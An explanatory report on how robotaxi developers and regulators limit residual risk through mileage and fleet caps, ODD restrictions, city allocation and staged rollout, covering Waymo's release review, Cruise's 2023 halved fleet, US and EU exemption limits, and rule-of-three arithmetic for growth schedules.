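# How deployment caps, allocation across locations and phased rollout limit the residual risk of AI fleets

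## What risk remains when a robotaxi release is approved

A robotaxi is a taxi that drives with nobody at the wheel. Before a company lets a new version of its driving software carry passengers, it has to decide that the software is safe enough. It also has to decide how much the new version may drive, in which cities, and how fast to extend it from a few cars to the whole fleet. These limits matter because testing never eliminates the chance of a crash, and the expected number of crashes rises with the miles driven. Developers of general-purpose AI models make similar decisions when they open a model to selected users first or restrict what users may do with it. Robotaxi fleets have more explicit limits, though, and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has published the fullest account of them.

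### Level 4 driving and the risk left over

Robotaxis are Level 4 systems on the driving automation scale from the standards body SAE International. As Waymo (2020) explained in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*, a Level 4 system does all of the driving, including getting itself to safety when something breaks, without relying on a person to take over. Unlike a Level 5 system, it does this only within its operational design domain (ODD), a stated set of conditions such as road types, speeds, weather and time of day. If a car ends up outside its ODD, for example in weather its designers didn't plan for, it should stop somewhere safe. Waymo's remote staff can respond when a car requests help with a confusing scene, or tell it to pull over, but they can't drive it.

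A release is a version of the software that the developer has approved for a specific use. The fleet is all the vehicles that one developer operates with the same or closely related software. Waymo reviews more than the code when it approves a release, because the same software can behave differently on different hardware or streets. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* lists safety-relevant software updates, entirely new areas and new vehicle platforms as occasions for a fresh review. According to the company's 2020 paper, approving a car for residential streets with a 25 mph limit may require a different analysis from approving the same car for a mix of speeds and traffic.

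Residual risk is the risk that remains after the developer has applied all its planned safety measures. For a robotaxi, that includes crashes the software will fail to avoid, hardware faults, cyberattacks and cars that stop dead in a traffic lane. Developers claim the "absence of unreasonable risk" because nobody can promise to eliminate all risk. Both industry standards and regulation currently define safety this way, according to *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Waymo staff on how the company approves a release.

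This is a weaker claim than "no risk", and it depends on what counts as "unreasonable". Comparing the car with human drivers helps somewhat, but the developer has to choose which drivers. Waymo considered several options in 2020. An ordinary licence test sets too low a bar, since it covers only basic skills in normal driving. Comparing a robotaxi only with drunk or drowsy drivers would test nothing, since it never gets drunk or drowsy. Waymo settled on a benchmark that reflects a competent, safe driver, and adjusts it to the conditions the car will face. It also admitted that nobody had yet presented a fully satisfactory set of metrics for the comparison. In practice, then, the developer defines "unreasonable" through targets that it sets for itself and checks before launch.

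### The readiness review

Before launch, the developer conducts an internal readiness review to decide whether to approve or refuse the deployment. Waymo has described its approach in three papers. The 2020 paper describes its testing methods and the principle of "purposeful gradualism". When Waymo removes the human driver, it starts with a small operational design domain (ODD) and a small volume of driving, then gradually increases both if the system performs as expected.

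Waymo's *A Blueprint for AV Safety* announced a 2023 paper on the safety case, a formal argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for public roads. It described the company's approach as layered, dynamic and credible. "Layered" refers to hazards at three levels: the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour and the running of the service. "Credible" refers to a method for testing whether the arguments and evidence hold up. "Dynamic", the part most relevant to deployment limits, means that Waymo repeats the assessment as things change. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025), an outside summary, describes safety in three phases: an emergent property during development, an acceptable prediction at approval, and a growing confidence afterwards. Approval therefore rests on a prediction, which may be wrong, about a release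 that has yet to do most of its driving.

The 2025 paper is about the approval itself. Favarò and colleagues list twelve criteria, half of which concern how the car drives:

- collision avoidance in conflicts that other road users start
- predicted collision rates
- stops, slowings and strandings that impede traffic
- compliance with the rules of the road
- behaviour around pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists
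- performance in scenarios with a high potential for injury

Another three cover hazard analysis of the whole system, cybersecurity, and verification that the system meets its written requirements. The rest deal with problems as they turn up. Waymo rates software bugs by their worst plausible outcome, tracks open risks against deadlines, and monitors the fleet on the road, with the option to suspend some or all of the service.

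Only some of these criteria produce the sort of number that a mileage limit could use. The clearest is predicted collision risk. Waymo uses real and simulated collisions and near misses to estimate collisions per million miles at each level of severity, then compares the result with a human rate adjusted to be comparable. In collision avoidance testing, Waymo instead puts the software through a set of conflicts and scores whether it does better or worse than a reference driver, such as a model of an unimpaired human watching the danger. Other criteria mostly measure whether people have finished their work. Part of the system safety criterion, for instance, is the share of planned safety analyses that engineers have completed.

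The risk from a security hole can't be converted into an equivalent rate of minor collisions. According to the paper, a fully quantitative sum of risks from such different sources "is not currently achievable", so Waymo combines the criteria by judgement. No criterion formally outranks the others, and a single bad indicator seldom decides the outcome, although single events have in the past blocked a whole deployment or restricted one that was already running.

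Not calculating a total risk seems defensible, because the total would have to include guesses about how often attacks will happen or how many dangerous scenarios nobody has thought of yet, and those guesses could easily outweigh the parts that Waymo can measure. But it also means that nobody outside the company can recompute the verdict. Two competent committees could read the same twelve reports and reach different conclusions, and the paper has no formula for deciding between them.

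Only some of the evidence comes from testing the candidate release. Some comes from miles that earlier releases drove, where Waymo judges that those releases are still relevant to how the new one behaves. The more the new release differs from the earlier ones, the less their miles help predict its behavior. Favarò and colleagues acknowledge that different kinds of data give different degrees of confidence in the prediction.

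The decision to release goes through three tiers of people. Each evaluation method has an owner, who maintains the technical standard, proposes targets and writes a report on the release under review. A steering committee of senior technical and management leaders reviews the reports, drafts a recommendation and formalises the guidance on targets for each planned release. The Safety Board makes the final decision on both the targets and the release, and is accountable for the whole process. In 2020 Waymo described the Board as executives from its safety, engineering and product teams.

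Waymo sets or reconfirms its targets before each evaluation cycle, which makes it harder to lower them after disappointing results. The people who write the safety case are independent of those who run the evaluations, and another internal reviewer checks for bias, but all of them work for Waymo. According to the 2020 description, executives responsible for launching the product also help decide whether it launches. Regulators can intervene, but the approval chain in the 2025 paper is entirely internal.

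### Approval settles how, as well as whether

The paper's central point is that the Safety Board decides both whether a release is suitable for deployment and, in the same meeting, how to deploy it. Favarò and colleagues treat the second decision as a safety measure in its own right and name four ways to control residual risk at this stage.

The Board can approve a release but exclude from its operational design domain (ODD) a condition in which it has less confidence; the paper's example of a newer capability is driving in denser fog. During the rollout window, the new release goes to part of the fleet first in each area, on a schedule that Waymo has fixed beforehand and with extra monitoring at the start. The Board also sets a deployment cap in the form of a maximum mileage for the fleet.

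Finally, Waymo decides how to distribute the permitted miles among locations. This matters even when the ODD is the same everywhere, because a mile within it can carry a different risk in different places. For example, a release may be allowed to drive in rain up to a certain intensity, but one city may get far more of that rain than another, or have weather that is harder to predict. Favarò and colleagues add that Waymo doesn't distribute miles this way to disfavour any one city.

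The paper treats all four measures as ways to manage residual risk, but they act on different parts of it. Let r be the rate of harm per mile in a given place and m the miles the fleet drives there. The expected harm is the sum of r × m over all places. Removing a condition from the ODD removes miles where r is high or poorly known. Moving miles between cities changes the weight of each city's r. A fleet-wide cap limits the total miles without changing any r, and it equals the harm one is willing to accept divided by the highest rate consistent with the evidence. A gradual rollout keeps m small for the new release during the weeks when its r is least certain.

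A cap limits the number of encounters between robotaxis and other road users, and so how many people get hurt if the prediction turns out to be wrong. It doesn't make any single encounter safer, so a cyclist who meets a robotaxi at a junction runs the same risk from that car whether the fleet has four hundred vehicles or four thousand.

Waymo defines the context of a review as the vehicle and its configuration, the ODD, the locations and the size of the deployment. Several criteria depend on that context. For example, the target rates for cars that block traffic vary with the scale Waymo is seeking, which makes sense, since fifty cars stalled on the same evening could jam a city. Reviewers therefore assess the size of the deployment, and the Board can adjust it instead of simply approving or rejecting the release. A release that looks too risky for the whole fleet may be acceptable with fewer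 miles in fewer places.

Waymo has this option because it runs the cars itself. A carmaker that sells vehicles to the public can't easily tell buyers to drive less or to stay out of Phoenix. In 2020, Waymo stressed that continued direct control over its vehicles lets it scale up gradually, detect problems at once and fix them quickly. It argued that approval methods designed for consumer cars therefore don't fully fit its situation.

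The paper gives no numbers for any of this. It omits targets and benchmarks on purpose, on the grounds that industry and regulators first need to agree on which metrics to use, and it refers readers to other publications for how Waymo sets some of its targets. That may be a fair reason, but the paper says only that Waymo sets a maximum mileage, not what the maximum is or whether it has ever limited the fleet's driving. Any caps, thresholds or splits between cities from here on without a named source are therefore illustrations, not Waymo's figures.

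### The size of the fleet in late 2026

Waymo's fleet had 4,488 vehicles in November 2026. That count comes from two recalls, one of them over closed freeway lanes, that Waymo filed on 19 November with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). Each recall appears to cover the company's entire driverless fleet, which runs the fifth and sixth generations of its driving system (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

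A recall notice is a fairly good source for a fleet count. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers an earlier recall, records that Waymo reached its count by checking which vehicles were capable of driverless operation and what software each one carried. Waymo could do this because it owns all the vehicles. The count therefore covers cars that can drive without a human, some of which may be in the depot on any given day.

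Older filings show roughly how the fleet has grown. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covered 1,212 vehicles with software older than a November 2024 release. The agency estimated 3,067 vehicles in January 2026, when it opened the investigation *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). By June the count was 3,871, according to an NHTSA recall letter (2026). The January and June figures include only the fifth generation, so some of the apparent growth between June and November may come from adding the sixth generation to the count.

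El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) put Waymo's driving at 50 million autonomous miles a quarter in late October, or about 3.8 million a week. Spread over 4,488 vehicles, that is roughly 860 miles per vehicle per week. When Waymo published its 2020 paper, its cars had driven a total of 74,000 miles without a human driver, which the present fleet covers in a little over three hours.

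Ridership figures are less complete. In February 2026 Waymo reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six metropolitan areas, after 15 million rides in all of 2025, according to Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026). The February figure is probably well out of date, because Alphabet said in October that the service had reached 15 US cities (IBTimes UK, *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss*). California alone came close to that figure in September, with 1,528,823 driverless rides, or about 357,000 a week, according to state regulator data reported in Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026).

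Hubbard also found that Waymo now drives nearly half of its miles without a passenger, while cars head to a pickup or a depot or wait for work. An empty robotaxi can hit a pedestrian just as a full one can, so the number of rides is a poor measure of exposure, meaning the amount of use in which harm could occur. Waymo's cap limits miles, which include these empty trips.

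## Limiting how much a fleet may drive

Favarò and colleagues don't give a formula for the maximum mileage that Waymo's Safety Board sets for the fleet. The standard arithmetic for rare events provides a simple one and shows what a developer has to decide before it can calculate a limit.

### From a tolerated number of injuries to a mileage

Suppose a release causes serious injuries at a steady rate of λ (lambda) per million miles. Over m million miles, the expected number of serious injuries is λ × m. At a rate of 0.1 per million miles, for example, the expected number over 20 million miles is 2. The expected number is the average over many imagined repetitions of the same driving, so it can be a fraction.

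The developer controls m but doesn't know λ exactly. To set a cap it first picks K, the largest expected number of serious injuries it will tolerate over a stated period. It then needs a value for λ, and the cautious choice is the upper confidence bound: the highest rate still compatible with the evidence at a stated confidence, here 95%. If U stands for that bound, the developer needs U × m to be no more than K, which gives:

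maximum mileage = K ÷ U

Roughly 30 million relevant miles without a serious injury would support an upper bound of 0.1 serious injuries per million miles. If the developer tolerates an expected 0.5 serious injuries, the cap is 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5 million miles.

An expected half an injury is easier to picture as a probability. If injuries occur independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of none is e^−K. For K = 0.5 that is 61%, which leaves a 39% chance of at least one serious injury, including a 9% chance of two or more.

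A 39% chance may seem high for a cautious limit. But it applies only if the true rate is as bad as the evidence allows. If the true rate is 0.02, the same 5 million miles carry an expected 0.1 injuries and about a 10% chance of any. A board that still finds 39% too high can choose a smaller K, and pay for it in miles:

| Tolerated expected number of serious injuries (K) | Chance of at least one, if the true rate equals the bound | Maximum mileage at a bound of 0.1 per million miles |
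|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 0.5 million |
| 0.1 | 10% | 1 million |
| 0.5 | 39% | 5 million |
| 1 | 63% | 10 million |
| 2 | 86% | 20 million |

The table has no row for a K of zero. Any software that might injure someone carries some expected harm as soon as it drives, so the cap in that row would be zero miles. How far above zero to set K is a value judgement that can't be derived from the formula.

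A developer could get a much larger cap by using its best estimate of the rate instead of the upper bound. With a best estimate of 0.02, the same K of 0.5 would allow 25 million miles. But if the rate were actually 0.1, those miles would bring an expected 2.5 serious injuries and a 92% chance of at least one. Using the upper bound makes this mistake less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a method that is right 95% of the time will sometimes produce a bound that is too low.

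K also needs a time period. A developer that tolerates 0.5 expected injuries per quarter tolerates 2 per year, but one that tolerates 0.5 per release and puts out ten releases a year tolerates 5. Each approval might look cautious on its own even if the yearly total is not.

Waymo's fleet was driving about 50 million miles a quarter in late 2026, so it would use up a 5-million-mile cap in nine days. To drive for a full quarter with K at 0.5, the fleet would need a bound of 0.01 serious injuries per million miles. A cap that barely restricts a small pilot service can therefore stop a large fleet, unless the developer raises the cap as the evidence improves.

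### The strictest severity level sets the cap

A developer needs to calculate a separate mileage limit for each level of collision severity, because it will tolerate far fewer deaths than broken bones. Waymo already predicts collision rates per million miles at each level, so it has the inputs for these calculations.

Suppose the developer tolerates an expected 0.05 deaths over the same period and has an upper bound of 0.02 deaths per million miles. The limit on deaths then allows 0.05 ÷ 0.02 = 2.5 million miles, while the limit on serious injuries allows 5 million. The cap has to be 2.5 million miles, since driving 5 million would bring expected deaths to twice the tolerated number. At 2.5 million miles, the chance of a death is about 5%. Expected serious injuries fall to 0.25, with a 22% chance of at least one.

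Including minor injuries might not change how far the fleet may drive. If their rate is bounded at 2 per million miles and the developer tolerates 20, the limit for minor injuries is 10 million miles, but the limit at another severity level would stop the fleet long before that. In general, the developer divides the tolerated number (K) by the bound on the rate (U) at every severity level and uses the smallest result.

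The level that allows the fewest miles may be the one with the least evidence, rather than the one where the software performs worst. Even if the software is close to perfect, thirty million miles without a death support an upper bound no lower than 0.1 deaths per million miles. With that bound, the tolerated 0.05 deaths would allow only 500,000 miles. Reaching a bound of 0.02 by counting deaths alone takes about 150 million miles without a death. A developer that wants to launch sooner has to infer the death rate from milder collisions, near misses and simulation, and its cap is then only as reliable as that inference.

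### What a mileage cap leaves unchanged

Lowering the cap from 5 million to 2.5 million miles halves the expected number of injuries but does not change λ, so each encounter remains as dangerous as before.

A cap on miles lowers the yearly risk to people who live in the service area, because fewer robotaxis pass them. How much it lowers that risk depends on where the fleet drives its remaining miles. If the fleet drives all 5 million miles in one city, that city gets ten times the robotaxi traffic it would get if the company spread them evenly over ten cities.

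The bound also holds only for the kind of driving that produced it. Suppose the figure of 0.1 comes from quiet suburbs, and the developer then uses its 5 million miles in a dense city centre, where the true rate is 0.3. The expected number of serious injuries is 1.5, three times what the developer meant to accept, even though the fleet stayed within its cap.

The assumption that injuries occur independently can also be wrong. In a common-cause failure, one defect or outside event makes many units fail together. Consider a defect that has a 1% chance of appearing in a given quarter and would injure fifty people if it did. Its expected harm is 0.5 injuries, equal to K in the example above, so the formula gives the same result for it as for unrelated crashes that injure one person every two quarters on average, even though the defect could injure fifty people in a single quarter. To guard against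 this, a developer needs to limit how many cars can fail at once, which a mileage cap does only indirectly.

### Miles, vehicles or hours

A cap can also count vehicles or hours of operation. A fleet's miles equal the number of vehicles, times the hours each one drives, times its average speed, and capping one of these leaves the others free to grow.

A fleet at its cap of 1,000 vehicles would drive 5 million miles in just under six weeks if each vehicle averaged 860 miles a week, as Waymo's did in late 2026. If faster charging raised the average to 1,200 miles, it would take little more than four weeks. The company would still be complying with the cap, but weekly exposure would have risen by 40%.

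An hours cap has the same weakness when speed varies. A car averaging 12 mph on city streets covers 120 miles in ten hours, while one averaging 30 mph on a route with freeways covers 300. If the company allowed its cars on freeways, mileage could rise two and a half times under the same hours cap, and a crash at freeway speed is likely to be more severe.

A cap on miles suits collision risk, since developers measure collision rates per mile. It works less well for cars that stop in the wrong place, because a robotaxi stalled across a junction can block an ambulance without adding to the fleet's mileage. Waymo's own criterion for such cases considers how long the obstruction lasts. For this problem, a cap on the number of cars on the road at one time is more useful, because it limits how many can stall together.

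The cap's unit also changes the operator's incentives. Hubbard found that nearly half of Waymo's miles are empty. Under a mileage cap, a company that cut its empty driving from half of all miles to a quarter could drive 50% more miles with passengers. Under a vehicle cap, it gains by keeping each car on the road for as long as possible, even when the car is empty.

A regulator can also verify the number of vehicles more easily than their mileage. It can check registrations or visit depots, but it depends on the operator's records for mileage. That may be one reason governments, unlike Waymo, have mostly capped the number of vehicles.

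### Cruise's halved fleet in 2023

California's best-known cap applied to Cruise, then the robotaxi subsidiary of General Motors. One evening in August 2023, an emergency vehicle answering a call hit a driverless Cruise car that had entered a San Francisco junction on a green light, according to KQED's *Cruise Robotaxi Fleet Will Be Halved After 2 Crashes in San Francisco*. Hull (2023) reported for Bloomberg that the emergency vehicle was a fire engine and that the crash injured the robotaxi's passenger.

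The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, was investigating this and other incidents. Within days Cruise was limited to 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night. The DMV described this as a 50% reduction, so the earlier numbers must have been about 100 and 300.

Accounts differ on how voluntary the cut was. Hull wrote that officials had ordered it. The DMV said Cruise had agreed to it, and Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that the department had requested it. But the department also reserved the right to suspend or revoke Cruise's permits if it saw a risk to the public, so Cruise had little room to refuse. (In 2026, California gave the DMV an express power to restrict fleets.) The cap was to last until the investigation was over and Cruise had taken corrective action.

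On 2 October 2023, about six weeks later and with the cap still in force, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car also hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

The one collision that happened is not enough to show that the cap failed. If each car kept driving as much as before, the halved fleet covered in six weeks what the full fleet would have covered in three. The cap therefore halved the expected number of collisions over those weeks, but it did not rule one out.

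The cap couldn't have changed what happened once the pedestrian was under the car. The software made the car pull over after the collision, and the cars still on the road ran the same software. When Cruise recalled the software in November, the company estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. The higher of those rates, once in every 10 million miles, equals the bound of 0.1 per million miles in the worked example. At that rate, even a fleet limited to 5 million miles would have a 39% chance of at least one such collision.

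Halving the fleet also looks like a choice of a round number rather than the result of a calculation. That may be reasonable early in an investigation, when a regulator knows something is wrong but can't yet estimate how often it will recur. A smaller fleet exposes fewer people while investigators work, but it doesn't fix anything by itself. In Cruise's case, time ran out before anyone had found the most important fault.

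### The US limit of 2,500 exempt vehicles

Federal law also has a cap, but only for vehicles of unusual design. Many provisions of the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which NHTSA administers, are written for cars with a human driver who needs mirrors, wipers and a brake pedal. A company that builds a robotaxi without such equipment needs an exemption. Under *United States Code, Title 49*, a manufacturer can get one on safety grounds only if it will sell at most 2,500 of the exempted vehicles in the country in any 12-month period. A separate exemption for economic hardship is open only to manufacturers that built no more than 10,000 vehicles in their latest year of production.

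For years the limit was largely theoretical for robotaxis. Cruise requested an exemption for its Origin shuttle but never received it, as Levin notes in *In A First, U.S. Clears Zoox's Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis For Paid Rides*. Amazon's Zoox was the first company to receive one for a commercial service with a purpose-built robotaxi. Its vehicle has two facing benches and no steering wheel or pedals.

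NHTSA (2026) sought public comment on Zoox's application in March, and the agency's notice of the grant (2026) exempts the vehicle from parts of eight standards from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028. To grant the exemption, the agency had to find that the vehicle was at least as safe overall as one that meets every standard. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles in each of the two years, so its fleet can grow to 5,000 (Transport Topics, *Amazon's Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*). A limit on yearly additions doesn't hold exposure steady, because the cars from the first year are still driving in the second.

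The annual cap barely limits Zoox for now. When the company recalled its whole fleet in July 2026 over problems with detecting heavy smoke, it had 105 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *Amazon’s Zoox wins first US approval for paid robotaxis without human controls*. That is about 4% of the number it may add in a single year.

The exemption's conditions probably restrain Zoox more. NHTSA will issue "Operational Authorizations", which may expand as the technology matures. Zoox must report crashes and inappropriate stops, publish maps of where its vehicles operate, and keep its remote operators in the United States. It can't sell the vehicles to the public. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told Reuters that the agency could withdraw the exemption if it saw major safety problems. Zoox also needs any required state approvals, including permits from two California agencies, before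 it can charge fares.

The cap doesn't apply to Waymo, although Waymo's fleet of 4,488 vehicles is more than forty times larger. Waymo's cars have steering wheels and pedals, so they need no exemption. Tesla's current robotaxis are ordinary Model Ys, but its new Cybercab has no human controls and would need one. This makes the cap an odd way to limit risk from automated driving, since two fleets with identical injury rates per mile can face different limits because only one has human controls.

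The rule makes more sense for its original purpose of limiting how many vehicles depart from the standards for brakes, glass, lights and crash protection. If a waived requirement turns out to have mattered, only a few thousand vehicles are affected. NHTSA addresses how well the software drives separately, through the conditions on the exemption.

### Attempts to raise the US limit

Congress spent much of 2026 discussing a higher limit. The SELF DRIVE Act and companion legislation would raise it from 2,500 to 90,000 vehicles, according to Reason's *The Self-Driving Car Fight in Congress Isn't Really About Safety at All* (2026). In return, manufacturers would have to certify their own systems against a safety case. A House subcommittee passed the bill in February by 12 votes to 11.

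If each exempt vehicle drove as much as Waymo's cars do, a fleet of 2,500 would cover about 112 million miles a year, and a fleet of 90,000 about 4 billion. At the illustrative bound of 0.1 serious injuries per million miles, the expected number of serious injuries would rise from 11 a year to about 400. To keep it at 11, a company would have to show a rate 36 times lower, or roughly one serious injury in 360 million miles. It could instead argue, for instance, that human drivers would have caused more injuries over those 4 billion miles, but it would then be justifying the fleet by comparison rather than by a fixed tolerance for harm.

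Reason, a libertarian magazine, complained that neither side in Congress was engaging with the safety data that could settle the dispute. The rival Senate bill, the Stay in Your Lane Act from Senators Ed Markey and Richard Blumenthal, would instead require each manufacturer to define an operational design domain for its system and prohibit driving outside it. The bill could allow a very large fleet as long as every car stays within that domain.

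The Trump administration wants to remove the numerical limit or at least raise it a lot. In July, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked Congress to "lift restrictive deployment caps", as Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reported. He paired the request with calls for mandatory safety management systems and national data sharing.

None of this had changed the law by late 2026. The *Motor Vehicle Modernization Act of 2026*, a broader bill on NHTSA's safety programmes, looked like a possible route for new rules on automated vehicles. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it by 48 votes to 1 and sent it on for consideration as part of a large highway bill, according to Fleet Maintenance's *House committee advances Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, which includes R2R provisions*. At the end of September, a trade group for windscreen repairers was still asking Congress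 to amend the modernization bill, according to CollisionWeek's *Auto Glass Safety Council Urges Congress to Strengthen Right-to-Repair Protections* (2026).

The full House never voted on the highway bill. Existing highway funding was due to expire on 11 December, and Land Line's *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?* predicted that Congress would pass a temporary extension and leave a long-term bill to the Congress that convenes in January 2027. It was unclear whether the new members would take up the old bill or start again.

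The limit could lose most of its effect without any vote. NHTSA is rewriting the standards that assume a human driver, and its announcement *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* says individual exemptions may become unnecessary once the agency finishes. The agency's list for revision includes seven of the eight standards from which Zoox needed relief, but not the one on glazing. If a robotaxi without a steering wheel can meet the revised standards, its maker won't need an exemption, and the 2,500 limit won't apply to it.

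### Limits in Europe and in Washington, DC

The European Union has used a similar limit. Its 2018 vehicle approval regulation has a lighter procedure for "small series", which for passenger cars means no more than 1,500 vehicles of each type a year across the Union. When the European Commission adopted technical rules for fully automated vehicles in 2022, it at first limited approvals to small series. In 2025 it set out plans to loosen this restriction.

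The EU limit applies to vehicles of one type, whereas the American limit applies to vehicles under an exemption. A European manufacturer with two approved types could therefore put twice as many cars on the road, and if both types ran the same driving software, the exposure to any fault in it would double. Both limits restrict only how many vehicles are added each year, so the total fleet can keep growing.

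A bill in Washington, DC, would cap the total number of robotaxis in the city. Fox 5 DC's *Updated DC bill aims to regulate autonomous vehicles by 2028* reports that Councilmember Charles Allen's revised bill, which was heading for a committee vote in November 2026, would make robotaxi services possible by 2028 and allow at most 800 automated vehicles across all operators. *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026) reports a further limit of 200 vehicles per operator. Allen's aims include preventing congestion and raising revenue as well as safety, and the bill would also give rideshare drivers the right to organise.

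Four operators with 200 cars each would fill the city's total of 800, so the total would restrict operators only if a fifth arrived. At Waymo's average mileage, 200 cars would drive about 9 million miles a year, and 800 would drive about 36 million. The limit per operator restricts how many cars one company's defect can affect if the operators use different software, while the city's total restricts how much robotaxi traffic residents encounter overall.

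## Raising the limit as evidence accumulates

When a service is new, its cars have driven few miles, so the upper bound on their injury rate is high and the cap formula gives a low cap. More miles would lower the bound, but each one carries a risk that the developer hasn't yet measured. Developers usually proceed in steps, driving a little, seeing whether anyone gets hurt, and using the result to justify driving somewhat more. Statistics can help decide how big each step may be.

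### What a clean record proves

Suppose a fleet drives m million miles without a serious injury. If the true rate is λ per million miles, the chance of such a clean record is e^−λm, which falls to 5% when λ × m is about 3. At any higher rate the fleet would have had a better than 95% chance of seriously injuring someone. The upper bound at 95% confidence is therefore:

upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ m

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives the earlier figure of 0.1 serious injuries per million miles after 30 million miles without one. To halve the bound, the developer has to double the mileage.

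The rule can be adapted to records that include serious injuries. After one injury the 3 becomes 4.7, which raises the bound by more than half. After two it becomes 6.3, and after three it becomes 7.8.

Road deaths are so rare that the rule requires very long test distances. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the US research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. The US road death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car did no worse, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by that rate). A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Some of the other demonstrations they considered would take hundreds of billions of miles. They concluded that test driving alone could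 not establish safety before the cars went on sale.

Waymo's fleet now drives 275 million miles in about sixteen months, so the distance is no longer unrealistic. But the calculation assumes that the cars and the way people use them stay the same, and that the developer has no other evidence. Lorenzo Strigini, who studies software reliability at City, University of London, defended the result under those assumptions in an email exchange that appears in Jones (2025), *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. He wrote that a developer needs to wait a long time if accident-free driving is its only evidence.

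### A schedule for growth

The rule of three can also set the size of each stage. Suppose the developer tolerates 0.3 expected serious injuries per stage, calculated at the upper bound on the injury rate. After m miles without a serious injury, that bound is 3 ÷ m per mile, so the next stage may cover 0.3 ÷ (3 ÷ m) = 0.1 × m miles. Each stage can therefore add 10% to the fleet's total mileage, as long as no serious injury occurs.

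Starting from 30 million clean miles, the schedule looks like this:

| Stage | New miles (millions) | Total miles (millions) | Bound after the stage, if nobody is seriously injured (per million miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 30 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 33 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 36 | 0.08 |
| 7 | 5.3 | 58 | 0.05 |
| 24 | 27 | 295 | 0.01 |

The total roughly doubles in seven stages and grows tenfold in 24. A bolder developer, using the tolerance of 0.5 from the earlier examples, can add about 17% at each stage and double the total in four or five stages.

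Suppose the software is as bad as the first bound allows, causing 0.1 serious injuries per million miles. Over the first seven stages it would cause 2.8 serious injuries on average, with about a 6% chance of causing none. So the schedule would very probably expose the problem before the mileage had doubled, but only after the cars had seriously injured someone.

After the first injury, the next stage shrinks from 10% of past mileage to about 6%, so the schedule slows but continues. Growth eventually stops being exponential because no real fleet has an injury rate of zero. If the true rate is 0.02 serious injuries per million miles, or one every 50 million miles on average, the bound approaches 0.02 and the stages level off at 15 million miles each. The developer can then lengthen them only by improving the software or tolerating more injuries.

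Waymo has been growing faster than one such stage per quarter. Its total was 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on insuring driverless cars. By the end of June 2026 it was 271.3 million, according to Waymo's safety data hub, which by then also included Atlanta. That growth equals four or five 10% stages in six months. A tolerance of 0.3 expected serious injuries per stage would add up to as much as 1.5 over that period.

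### Starting with some confidence

The simple schedule does not use what the developer knew before the first mile. Engineers who have spent years verifying a system usually have some reason to think it's safe. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety*, whose first version dates from 2021, offers a way to use that belief without claiming more knowledge than they have. In the published version, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) ask how likely the system is to complete a given amount of future driving without a mishap, rather than what its exact accident rate is.

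The idea predates robotaxis, and *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes it for aircraft. Flight tests can't show that a new aircraft type will fly safely for its whole working life, which may run to tens of millions of flights. But they might give enough confidence for the first six months, when only a few of the aircraft are in service. Safe operation during those months then gives confidence for the next six, with a larger fleet.

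Bishop and colleagues begin with P, the probability, judged before operation starts, that the self-driving system has no design fault that could ever cause a mishap. With probability 1 − P it does have such a fault, and they assume nothing about how often the fault would show itself. The system then completes some amount of driving without a mishap. Their theorem gives the lowest probability of a further mishap-free stretch that is compatible with P. If the future stretch is k times as long as the past one, that probability is the smallest value of

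[P + (1 − P) × x^(1+k)] ÷ [P + (1 − P) × x]

over all x between 0 and 1, where x is the chance that a faulty system would have survived the past driving.

If P = 0.9 and the future period is five times as long as the past one, the worst case is a fault that had a 69% chance of causing no mishap so far. A much more active fault would probably have caused one already, and a much less active one would do little harm in the period ahead. The clean record lowers the probability that the system is faulty from 10% to about 7%. If it is faulty, it has an 84% chance of a mishap in the period ahead. Multiplying the two gives a 6% chance of a mishap, so the developer can be 94% confident that there will be none.

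A fleet that has driven a million miles without a serious injury could therefore drive another five million. The rule of three gives a far stricter limit. For a 95% chance of no serious injury, even if the true injury rate is at the upper bound, the fleet could add only 17,000 miles, or 1.7% of its past mileage. The 10% schedule adds more miles per stage only because it allows a 26% chance of at least one serious injury in each stage at that same rate.

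The gain comes from the prior belief, as the requirements for 95% confidence in no mishap show:

| Future driving, as a multiple of past driving | Prior confidence needed that the system has no dangerous fault |
|---|---|
| 0.04 | 7% |
| 0.2 | 50% |
| 1 | 82% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 100 | 95% |

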